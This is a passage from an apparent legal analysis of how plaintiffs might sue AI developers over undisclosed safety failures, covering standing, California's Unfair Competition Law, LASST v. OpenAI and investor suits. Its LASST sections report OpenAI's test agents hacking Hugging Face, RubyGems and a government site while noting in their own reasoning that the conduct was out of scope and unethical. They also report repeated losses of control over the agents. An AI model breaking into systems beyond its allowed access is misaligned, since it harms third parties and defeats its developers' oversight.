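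Lawsuits may also make future reports less frank. A developer's lawyers may advise it to publish less, or to commission an investigation through a law firm and claim that the results are privileged. Courts do not always accept that claim. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report on it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. But the people suing Capital One already had a pending case, while a person outside an AI company would still be trying to get one.

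### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tests how well these descriptions match what goes wrong. It compares 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings by 328 companies and other organisations that had provided or used the AI systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and the risk descriptions into the same 24 types of risk, and a human check of 100 incidents agreed closely with the main model.

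For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had company filings from both before and after. In half of these cases, the company mentioned the relevant type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

The share of incidents that company filings did not cover at all fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the test is lenient, because a general sentence about AI errors counts as disclosing every incident of that type. The companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, fewer than 2%. When a risk they had warned of came about, they usually left the warning unchanged or revised it only in general terms.

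A plaintiff can use a general warning to show that a company knew a kind of harm was possible, much as the fuel producers in *Diamond* used the government's own estimates, but not to show that anything happened. The filings are probably even less informative about hidden work than these figures suggest, because the incident databases rely on press coverage and so omit failures that never became public. The study also leaves out companies that do not file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

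Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that someone can make them pay for. A person who suffers discrimination or a privacy violation may have a claim, but harm spread across society rarely gives anyone one. This is an inference, because the researchers did not observe what incidents cost the companies. If they are right, plaintiffs face a second circular problem: a risk that nobody can sue over costs the company little, so the company has no reason to warn investors, and the people who might sue remain uninformed.

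### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Disclosure laws may be unconstitutional. In December 2025 xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to block another California law, AB 2013. The law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering 12 topics such as its sources, its size and whether it includes personal information. These summaries would not reveal any of the four example situations, but xAI's arguments could also apply to laws about safety.

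xAI's main argument is that California is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. The outcome depends heavily on which test the judges apply. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three, two of which take their names from Supreme Court cases.

| Test | What the law must satisfy | How laws usually fare |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest | They rarely survive |
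| *Central Hudson* | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | They can survive |
| *Zauderer* | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Most disclosure laws survive |

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It argues that the law singles out certain content and aims to influence the views its models express, pointing to a supporter's statement about biased data. California answers that the summaries are facts about a product, which help people compare AI systems and judge their limitations. A coalition supporting the state compares them to ingredient labels and nutrition facts, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

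xAI also claims that its datasets are trade secrets, and that forcing it to reveal them takes its property without compensation. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, quotes the company's argument that the datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public". On appeal, xAI has added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

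Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, argues that xAI's claim that the state has taken its property is stronger because AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022, before the law existed. Developers of the earlier systems could not have known they would have to disclose anything. But OpenAI and Anthropic posted fairly general summaries and did not sue. If the attorney general accepts summaries like theirs, xAI will struggle to explain why complying would reveal any secrets. Its remaining argument is that the law is too vague to follow.

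On 4 March 2026 Jesus Bernal, a federal judge in California, refused xAI's request to block the state's AI training disclosure law while the case continued. In extracts quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasoned that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between products. He applied *Central Hudson* and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, although it had "a distinct possibility" of doing so. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had not shown how its own differed from its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".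 xAI lost partly because it gave too few specific facts about its own work, and a lack of such facts also defeats many plaintiffs who sue AI developers.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Developers must still publish their summaries in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it is over.

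### What a ruling could mean for safety disclosure

A ruling for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do limited damage to safety laws. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets, which Sokhansanj calls a safety valve. A broad ruling that disclosure laws must survive strict scrutiny would be far more serious. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that such a ruling could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports California in the case, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" but the consequences of a win could be very large.

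A victory for California might not protect SB 53, because assessing catastrophic risk involves judgment, while training-data summaries are mostly factual. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law required businesses to give opinions about harmful content. A developer could argue that SB 53 also requires opinions, in this case about how dangerous its models are.

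California could reasonably answer that SB 53 mostly lets developers set their own thresholds and describe their own methods. In a case about social media, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. A report that someone stole a model's weights and people died as a result is also much closer to plain fact than an opinion about harmful content is.

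The duties most directly about hidden work may be the hardest to defend as commercial speech. Bernal relied on the fact that summaries help customers compare products, but nobody can buy a model that a developer uses only internally. California could argue that confidential safety reports to an agency are an ordinary part of regulating a dangerous activity. That argument might not be enough, because the reports in the child-safety case were also confidential.

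If the courts struck down only the requirement for confidential reports, regulators would lose more than plaintiffs, who cannot read those reports anyway. Losing the published frameworks and transparency reports would hurt plaintiffs directly. In the example of the March conference and the May test, the plaintiff could show that the developer had skipped a test only because the developer had published a promise to run one and the date it ran one.

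## Suing in a state court instead

Article III limits only federal courts. A person who has gathered enough facts for a complaint can file it in a state court, and most claims against AI developers, such as nuisance, negligence and unfair business practices, come from state law. Each state sets its own standing rule, and some are much easier to meet than the federal one. In September 2026 an advocacy group relied on California's rule to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, although the group knew of no hack of its own systems.

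### Why Article III does not bind state courts

In *ASARCO Inc. v. Kadish* (1989), Arizona taxpayers and a teachers' association challenged the flat royalty that companies paid for minerals from state land. They argued that federal law required the state to charge more, which would have meant more money for schools. The Arizona Supreme Court ruled for them, and the mining companies took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court. Justice Kennedy thought the taxpayers and teachers would have lacked standing if they had sued in federal court. But the Court held that Article III does not bind state judges, even when they interpret federal law, and it affirmed the ruling for the plaintiffs. The Court could review the case because the Arizona ruling injured the companies by threatening their leases.

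A plaintiff can therefore win a case in state court that no federal judge would have agreed to hear.

### How much the states differ

States may adopt the federal test for standing, and some have. In *Heckman v. Williamson County* (2012), the Texas Supreme Court applied the three elements from *Lujan*. So someone who fears an attack with stolen model weights would gain little by suing in Texas, even though the state readily allows depositions before a lawsuit.

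North Carolina requires less of plaintiffs. A political committee ran a television advertisement supporting Dan Forest's opponent in the state's 2012 election for lieutenant governor, without the full disclosure that state law required. A statute let candidates sue for money over such advertisements. Forest won the election and could not show that the advertisement had harmed him. In *Committee to Elect Dan Forest v. Employees Political Action Committee* (2021), the North Carolina Supreme Court let his campaign sue anyway. It held that the state constitution does not require an injury in fact when the plaintiff claims that the defendant infringed her legal right. Under that rule, the 6,332 people who lost in *TransUnion* would probably have had standing, because they sued under a statute that gave each of them a right.

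Even under the North Carolina rule, a resident who worries about a skipped safety test would still need a law that entitles her to have the test done. She would also need a court with power over the developer. A state's courts can hear any claim against a company that is incorporated or has its headquarters there, but otherwise the claim must have some connection to the state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so it is the obvious place to sue them.

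California's constitution does not limit its courts to "cases" and "controversies", but those courts still turn some plaintiffs away. In *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), a job applicant claimed that a background-check form violated a federal statute. After a federal judge found that he lacked standing, he sued in a California court. The state appeals court also rejected his claim because the form had done him no concrete harm.

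### Removal to federal court, and back again

A defendant can often move a case from state court to federal court, which lawyers call removal. It can do so if the plaintiff relies on federal law, or if the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. In a suit for an injunction, judges decide how much is at stake by estimating what the order would be worth.

Removal to federal court can backfire on a defendant who wants to argue that the plaintiff has no injury. If the federal court lacks jurisdiction over a removed case, federal law requires the judge to send it back to state court, not dismiss it. The defendant must also show that the case belongs in federal court, including that the plaintiff has standing. A developer that removes a case over a remote danger must therefore be ready to argue that the danger has injured the plaintiff.

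In *Collier v. SP Plus Corporation* (2018), two customers sued a car-park operator in an Illinois state court because their receipts showed their credit cards' expiry dates, which federal law forbids. The company moved the case to federal court and then asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the customers had suffered no injury. The Seventh Circuit sent the case back to the state court.

Tamlyn Hunt gave up this protection by suing OpenAI in federal court. If he had sued in a Hawaii state court, OpenAI could probably have removed the case to federal court, but a federal judge who found that he lacked standing would have sent it back. The state judges would then have applied Hawaii's more lenient standing decisions, which Hunt cited in federal court without success.

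A plaintiff can make removal to federal court harder by suing a developer in its home state and only under state law. If the only ground for removal is that the parties come from different states, a defendant generally cannot remove a case filed in a state where it is a citizen. Some federal judges allow an exception if the defendant removes the case before the plaintiff formally serves it. A developer with government contracts might also argue that it was acting under a federal officer, which is a separate ground for removal.

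Even an unsuccessful removal can delay a case for years. Baltimore sued oil companies over climate change in a Maryland court in 2018. The companies moved the case to federal court, and the dispute over where it belonged lasted until 2023, when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to intervene and the case stayed in state court. Such a delay may be too long for someone who wants an order before a developer's next training run.

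### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of almost any other law, including many she could not enforce directly. A private plaintiff can obtain an injunction or the return of money, but not damages.

Until 2004 anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the public. Some lawyers with no injured client abused this by threatening small businesses over minor violations and collecting settlements. Voters responded with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the violation. The second requirement is stricter than the federal rule, because distress or loss of privacy alone does not satisfy it.

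The California Supreme Court has since made the loss fairly easy to prove, and even a very small one is enough. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), customers had bought locks labeled "Made in U.S.A.," although some of the parts or assembly work came from abroad. The locks worked, but the court held that a customer who would not have bought the lock without the label had lost money, because she had paid for something she did not want.

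A subscriber to an AI service could try the same argument about the abandoned framework. Suppose she paid $20 a month because the developer had promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, and the developer then stopped testing them. She could say that she would have paid less, or nothing, if she had known. But she would have to show that she relied on the promise, and few people choose a chatbot after reading its developer's safety framework. A hospital or bank that compared several developers' frameworks before signing a contract would be a more believable plaintiff.

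### When an organisation's own spending counts

An advocacy group that has bought nothing from a developer needs to show another kind of loss. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted staff time as such a loss. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of pressing doctors to stop sending patients to providers outside its network. The medical association sued under the UCL for an injunction, saying its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors when they could have been doing other work.

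The lower courts ruled for Aetna, but the Supreme Court revived the case. It held that an organisation loses money or property when it pays its staff to respond to an unfair practice, on three conditions:

- the organisation had a genuine mission before the dispute began;
- the practice threatens that mission;
- the spending is separate from the cost of the lawsuit and of preparing for it.

In the 2024 mifepristone case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot get into federal court by spending money to oppose the defendant. The Court did not overrule *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), from which the diversion theory grew. In *Havens*, a landlord falsely told a Black renter that no apartments were available, and a housing advice group complained that such lies made it harder to help its clients. In 2024 the Court read *Havens* as a case about direct interference with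 a group's existing services.

### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued the OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he acted after Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

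The main claim is based on an alleged violation of California's computer crime law, Penal Code section 502. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission or caused someone else to, took or used data from them, and introduced a "computer contaminant" (roughly, malicious code). The owner of a hacked computer can sue directly under section 502, but LASST does not own the computers, so it sues under the UCL.

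In its complaint, LASST also calls OpenAI's conduct unfair, whether or not that conduct broke another law. According to Lotz, the group objects that OpenAI makes unsafe decisions and leaves others to bear the harm, while urging them to improve their own cyber defences.

To show a loss, LASST alleges that the break-in took up "dozens of hours" of staff time, according to Bot Mutiny. Its employees put other projects aside to explain the incident to regulators, civil society groups and the public, and had given three briefings. LASST seeks injunctions and legal fees, but not damages. One injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, directly or through its agents. Another would forbid unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public.

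OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". It also points out that after the incident it published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards, National Law Review reports. No press report of a ruling, or of OpenAI's formal response in court, had turned up by mid-November 2026. OpenAI would find it hard to remove the case to federal court, because its headquarters are in San Francisco and LASST relies on state law.

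### Whether the breach caused the spending

LASST's standing depends on how closely its case resembles the medical association's.

| | *California Medical Association v. Aetna* | *LASST v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the conduct affected directly | Doctors, including the association's members | Hugging Face, a separate company |
| Staff time | 200 to 250 hours | "Dozens of hours" |
| What the staff did | Investigated the policy and advised doctors | Briefed regulators, civil society and the public |
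| The group's usual work | Representing doctors | Legal advocacy about dangerous technology |

The smaller number of hours should not matter. If "dozens" means 48 hours and LASST pays its staff $50 an hour, it spent $2,400, far more than a trifle.

OpenAI's best argument is that LASST chose to spend the time. Doctors needed the medical association's help with a policy aimed at them, but no client who had been hacked had come to LASST for help. If briefing people about a well-known event is enough for standing, every AI advocacy group in California could sue over every AI incident in the news. A judge might doubt that voters intended this when they adopted Proposition 64 to stop suits by people without an injury.

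LASST can reply that the medical association also had a choice, since it could have ignored Aetna's policy. But the court asked whether the policy threatened the association's mission and whether the association spent staff time in response to it. LASST's profile on a fundraising site, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, describes the group as focused on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. A developer whose agents hack another company plausibly threatens that mission.

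But the closer the briefings are to LASST's mission, the more they look like its ordinary work. The group says it works through the courts and public advocacy, and briefing regulators is public advocacy. If its staff would have spent September briefing people about some other AI danger, OpenAI's conduct may have changed only the subject of the briefings. The diversion could still be real, because responding to OpenAI could take staff time from other work that serves the same mission. LASST needs evidence of what it gave up, such as a postponed project or a late report.

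The condition about litigation costs is a particular problem for a group of lawyers. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, LASST says it had to teach its audiences about "the facts, legal issues, and potential dangers" of the incident. A lawyer who researches those issues for a briefing can use the same research in a complaint. Dated time records would help, especially if the briefings came before anyone at LASST decided to sue.

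OpenAI could also attack the California rule itself. In Proposition 64, voters declared that they wanted to stop lawyers from suing without a client who was "injured in fact" under the standing requirements of the U.S. Constitution. Since *Aetna*, the U.S. Supreme Court has read those requirements more strictly, so OpenAI could argue that courts should now read the UCL more strictly too. LASST would answer that voters adopted federal law as it stood in 2004, not later changes to it, and that only California's courts can decide what a California statute means. A trial judge must follow *Aetna* unless the California Supreme Court changes it. LASST therefore has a reasonable chance of showing standing at the start of the case, but it could have trouble keeping it once OpenAI can question its staff about those hours.

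### What LASST would still have to prove

Section 502 requires knowledge, and OpenAI has consistently described the break-in as unintended. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST can point to the company's decision to resume the tests on 7 July, two days after taking a compromised service offline. But OpenAI could have known that agents had misused an internal tool without knowing that they would break into Hugging Face.

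Some of the agents seem to have had that knowledge. LASST cites METR's finding that these agents described the conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees know when they act for it, but an AI agent is not an employee, so whether its reasoning can count as its developer's knowledge is a new question.

LASST relies on Civil Code section 1714.46, which took effect in January 2026. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot blame its agents as if they were independent third parties. LASST must still prove knowledge, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

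The section also applies to AI that allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff". OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, while LASST's harm was lost staff time, so OpenAI could argue that the section does not apply to LASST. If LASST's loss is closely enough connected to the break-in to give it standing, a judge might well also treat it as harm caused by the AI. But the two questions involve different statutes, and a court could answer them differently.

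The injunction raises the same problem that defeated Adolph Lyons in federal court, because California judges also want evidence that a violation is likely to happen again. LASST is in a better position than Lyons because it only has to show that OpenAI's agents will probably break into somebody's computers, not that they will attack LASST. Constantin notes that the complaint lists other incidents, including an attack in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI can answer that it has since changed its testing.

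An order against "knowingly" entering other people's computers would add little to existing law except the threat of punishment for contempt of court. It would not specify how OpenAI should isolate a test or when it should stop one. Whitmer told Axios that he hoped an injunction would give the industry a reason to change how it develops AI. A judge who wanted to require specific safeguards would need evidence of which ones work and someone to check that OpenAI used them.

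### When no incident has happened

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed a much broader UCL suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. They asked a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Whitmer is one of their lawyers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the non-profits call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. No defendant had responded by 13 November.

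The non-profits use the developers' own warnings as evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning, in a document filed to sell shares to the public, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But these statements do not show that any of the four groups has lost money.

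The complaint also describes past incidents, such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Staff time spent on those incidents could support an order about AI agents that act without permission. It is weaker support for an order against developing more intelligent models, because the groups would have spent that time dealing with what existing agents did.

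Without an incident, a group must find both a practice that the UCL forbids and a reason to have spent money responding to it. The four example situations differ on both points.

| Situation | The forbidden practice | What the group could have spent time on |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly secured weights | Breaking a published promise about security | Warning hospitals or officials after a leak |
| The skipped test | Breaking a published promise to test | Comparing the developer's documents and alerting regulators |
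| The break-in | Unauthorised access to computers | Briefings, as in *LASST* |
| The abandoned framework | Failing to follow the framework | Explaining to officials and the public what changed |

A suit over a developer's abandoned framework could be one of the better cases in state court, though it is one of the weakest in federal court. California's SB 53 now requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so departing from it is unlawful. A group that had used the framework to advise cities or hospitals would have to redo that work, which is close to the interference with existing services in *Havens*.

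The developer would reply that SB 53 reserves civil penalties to the attorney general, and that courts do not let plaintiffs use the UCL to get around a clear ban on private suits. A group could answer that it is seeking only an injunction, and that the UCL usually lets plaintiffs base a claim on a law they could not enforce directly. The court's ruling on this question would matter more to suits over hidden work than the outcome of *LASST*, because most hidden work never produces a break-in.

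If a group cannot rely on SB 53, it could argue that the practice is unfair. California's appeals courts disagree about what counts as unfair when the dispute is not between competitors. Some weigh the harm of the practice against its benefits, while others require a link to a policy in an existing law. Under the first approach, a judge would have to weigh the benefits of advanced AI against the chance of a disaster, which many judges would consider a job for the legislature.

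Secrecy remains an obstacle under either approach. A group cannot divert its staff to deal with a skipped test it has never heard of. If it suspects one and pays people to investigate, the developer will argue that the investigation was preparation for a lawsuit.

### Public nuisance and the special-injury rule

A plaintiff can sue for public nuisance even if no statute forbids the defendant's conduct, which makes the claim attractive for new dangers. Hunt sued OpenAI for public nuisance, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed his claim for lack of federal standing. He would have faced a different obstacle in state court.

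Public officials normally bring public nuisance cases. Under California's Civil Code, a private person may sue only if the nuisance is "specially injurious" to her, and most states have a similar rule. Traditionally, her harm must differ from the public's in kind, not just in amount. In *Burgess v. M/V Tamano* (1973), a federal case about an oil spill off Maine, the court let fishermen and clam diggers sue because the oil had deprived them of their livelihood from the water. It did not let businesses that lost tourists sue, because their losses followed from the harm to the public's beaches.

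The rule is hardest to meet for people who fear a catastrophe. If stolen model weights put everyone in California at the same risk, nobody's injury is special. A hospital that has to turn away patients after an attack would probably meet the rule, as would Hugging Face after the July break-in. Courts can stop a nuisance before it does damage, but they generally want strong evidence that the damage is coming.

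Some decisions are more lenient. In *Birke v. Oakwood Worldwide* (2009), a California appeals court let a five-year-old girl sue her family's apartment complex over tobacco smoke in its outdoor areas, because the smoke made her asthma worse. An earlier California decision, *Venuto v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1971), had rejected similar complaints from people breathing a factory's polluted air. In *Akau v. Olohana Corporation* (1982), the Hawaii Supreme Court went further than *Birke* and let members of the public sue over beach access even if their injury was the same kind as everyone else's. They still needed an injury in fact and a way to prevent many separate suits, such as a class action. Hunt could have cited *Akau* in a Hawaii court to answer the objection that AI threatened everyone in the state equally, but he would still have had to show that AI had hurt him.

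The November suit tries to combine nuisance with the UCL. The non-profits accuse the developers of business practices that create a public nuisance, citing past incidents and future harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If a court accepts this combination, a group could rely on lost staff time instead of a special injury. The developers can object that the Civil Code bars private parties from suing over a public nuisance without a special injury, and that the UCL should not be a way around that rule. California's attorney general does not need a special injury or lost money to sue. He brought nuisance and UCL claims against OpenAI on 16 November, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

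## Plaintiffs with a direct stake: hacked companies, investors, donors and employees

Hugging Face has ordinary losses that any court would recognise, but it decided not to sue, so LASST had to base its case on lost staff time. Investors, donors and employees of AI developers can also have a personal stake. They more often have difficulty with the remedy, because an order that repairs one plaintiff's loss may leave the danger to everyone else unchanged.

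### Hacked companies

Hugging Face could seek the cost of rebuilding its machines, replacing credentials and hiring specialists. It could sue directly under section 502, the California computer crime law in LASST's case. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. But both laws require some form of knowledge or intent, and the federal act excludes claims over negligently designed software. In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would only have to prove that OpenAI's carelessness caused the damage. OpenAI could reply that courts often refuse compensation when carelessness causes purely financial losses.

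Hugging Face already has some of the evidence. Jacobs (2026) reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that the company used an AI model to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. It would need discovery to learn what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, because its own records cannot show that.

Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release complete records of the agents' activity and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. He told CNN that his company, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the desire for long litigation against the largest developers, according to the Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). Meeting these requests would help the public more than damages would, since damages would cover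 only Hugging Face's own losses. But OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote, and outsiders generally cannot enforce a private settlement.

Victims have other reasons not to sue. Defendants get discovery too, so a hacked company would have to hand over records of its own security failings, which its customers might then use against it. The company may also depend on the developer's models.

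National Law Review reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have found that their own AI systems broke into places they should not have. As of mid-November 2026, there were no known press reports of a lawsuit by any organisation that AI agents had breached. Hugging Face has until July 2028 to sue under the federal act and until July 2029 to sue under section 502, unless it gives up its claims in a settlement.

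Other victims may not know they have a claim. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to NPR. Some of those episodes may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI, but a business that did not notice an intrusion cannot sue until somebody tells it.

### Investors misled about safety

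Federal law lets investors sue for securities fraud if a company deliberately or recklessly made a false statement about something important, the investors relied on it when they traded, and they lost money because of it. Suppose a developer says that it tests every model for hacking ability before internal use, and an investor buys a share for $100. A newspaper then reveals that the developer skipped the tests, and the price falls to $80. Her $20 loss is a concrete injury, and she does not have to show that the untested model endangered anyone.

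A developer is safer from investor lawsuits if it says nothing about its risks. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that leaving something out is not fraud under the main securities rule unless the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. A vague assurance that safety comes first is unlikely to count as fraud either, because courts assume that investors do not rely on such statements. Investors can more easily sue over a specific promise in a safety framework, which gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

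The most useful precedent for hidden work is the investors' case against Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network had exposed users' private data for years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention, and Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit let the investors sue, reasoning that a company can mislead people by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. A developer that discovered a theft of its model weights and kept warning investors that a theft "could" happen would be in a similar position.

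The Wall Street Journal made the memo public. Securities plaintiffs often need that kind of leak because their complaint must contain specific facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness, and federal law normally halts discovery while the judge considers a motion to dismiss. Searches up to mid-November 2026 found no press report of a securities suit over a leading AI developer's statements about hidden safety work. The closest cases concern driving software. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by Tesla investors who said the company had exaggerated the safety of its driver-assistance systems.

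### Company records and suits against directors

Shareholders can sometimes see internal records before they sue. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where section 220 of the corporation law lets a shareholder inspect company records if she has a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing. She does not have to prove it or show that it caused her a loss. Since 2025, however, the law has mostly limited her to formal records, such as board minutes and materials prepared for directors. These could show that directors had heard the weights were easy to steal, or had never discussed the subject. They would not normally include engineers' messages or raw test results. The company can demand confidentiality, and many start-ups make employees waive the right to inspect records when they receive shares.

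A shareholder can then use the records to sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it, which is called a Caremark claim after a 1996 Delaware decision. She must show bad faith, meaning that the directors either made no real effort to set up a system for monitoring a serious risk or set one up and knowingly ignored its warnings. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after three people died after eating contaminated Blue Bell ice cream. A shareholder obtained records under section 220 that showed no sign that the board had any system for monitoring food safety, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed.

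These claims have been harder to make about computer security. After hackers used SolarWinds' software to get into its customers' systems, shareholders sued the company's directors. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2022, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the directors let the company break the law. California's SB 53 may help shareholders of AI developers show this, because a large developer that ignores its own safety framework now violates a statute.

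Any money from a Caremark claim goes to the company, but a settlement can also change how the company works. In 2021, Boeing settled a shareholder suit brought after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft. Insurers paid the company $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience. A similar settlement over hidden AI work could put an independent safety expert on the board. But such suits usually come after a disaster, because the company must have suffered a loss for its directors to repay.

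An advocacy group could buy a share in a listed developer, but it could then challenge only misconduct that took place while it owned the share. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Shareholders can sue over that balance only if together they own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, at least $2 million worth of shares. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, which would make a 2% stake worth about $17 billion.

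### The warning to SpaceX's investors

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and offered its own shares to the public in June. In May, Guidelight AI Standards, LASST, other AI safety groups and former OpenAI employees wrote to potential investors about xAI. According to JBizNews' *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks*, they argued that investors lacked the information to price the AI business reasonably. They asked whether SpaceX would keep competing to build the most advanced models and, if so, whether it would adopt the safety and security practices that its competitors increasingly share.

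SpaceX had no legal duty to answer the letter, but both sides could cite it if a safety failure at xAI caused the share price to fall and shareholders sued. The shareholders could use it to show that safety practices were important to investors, and SpaceX could use it to argue that the market already knew of the danger.

SpaceX listed on 12 June. Four days later, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC that SpaceX's filing left out key details about xAI, including the departure of its co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

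Buyers have a stronger claim over omissions from that filing than over a company's ordinary statements. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, they can sue the company over a materially false or incomplete registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. But they must trace their shares to the offering, which becomes practically impossible once insiders' unregistered shares trade on the same market. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) warned that SpaceX would let some early holders sell within two to three months, instead of the usual six or so. Anyone who bought shares after that would have little chance of using section 11, even if xAI's hidden failures later came to light.

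SpaceX also sought to send shareholder disputes to a Texas business court or to mandatory arbitration, and to bar class actions. An investor who lost $500 could hardly afford to pursue a claim alone. Arbitration could keep evidence about xAI's safety work from the public. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that lawyers expect challenges to these terms, and that the company could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

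SpaceX planned to require shareholders to hold 3% of its shares before they could sue on the company's behalf, as Texas law permits. Writing for public pension funds, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026) objected in *Letter to SpaceX re* that perhaps only Musk could meet that requirement. At the $1.25 trillion valuation they give for SpaceX and xAI combined, a 3% stake would be worth $37.5 billion.

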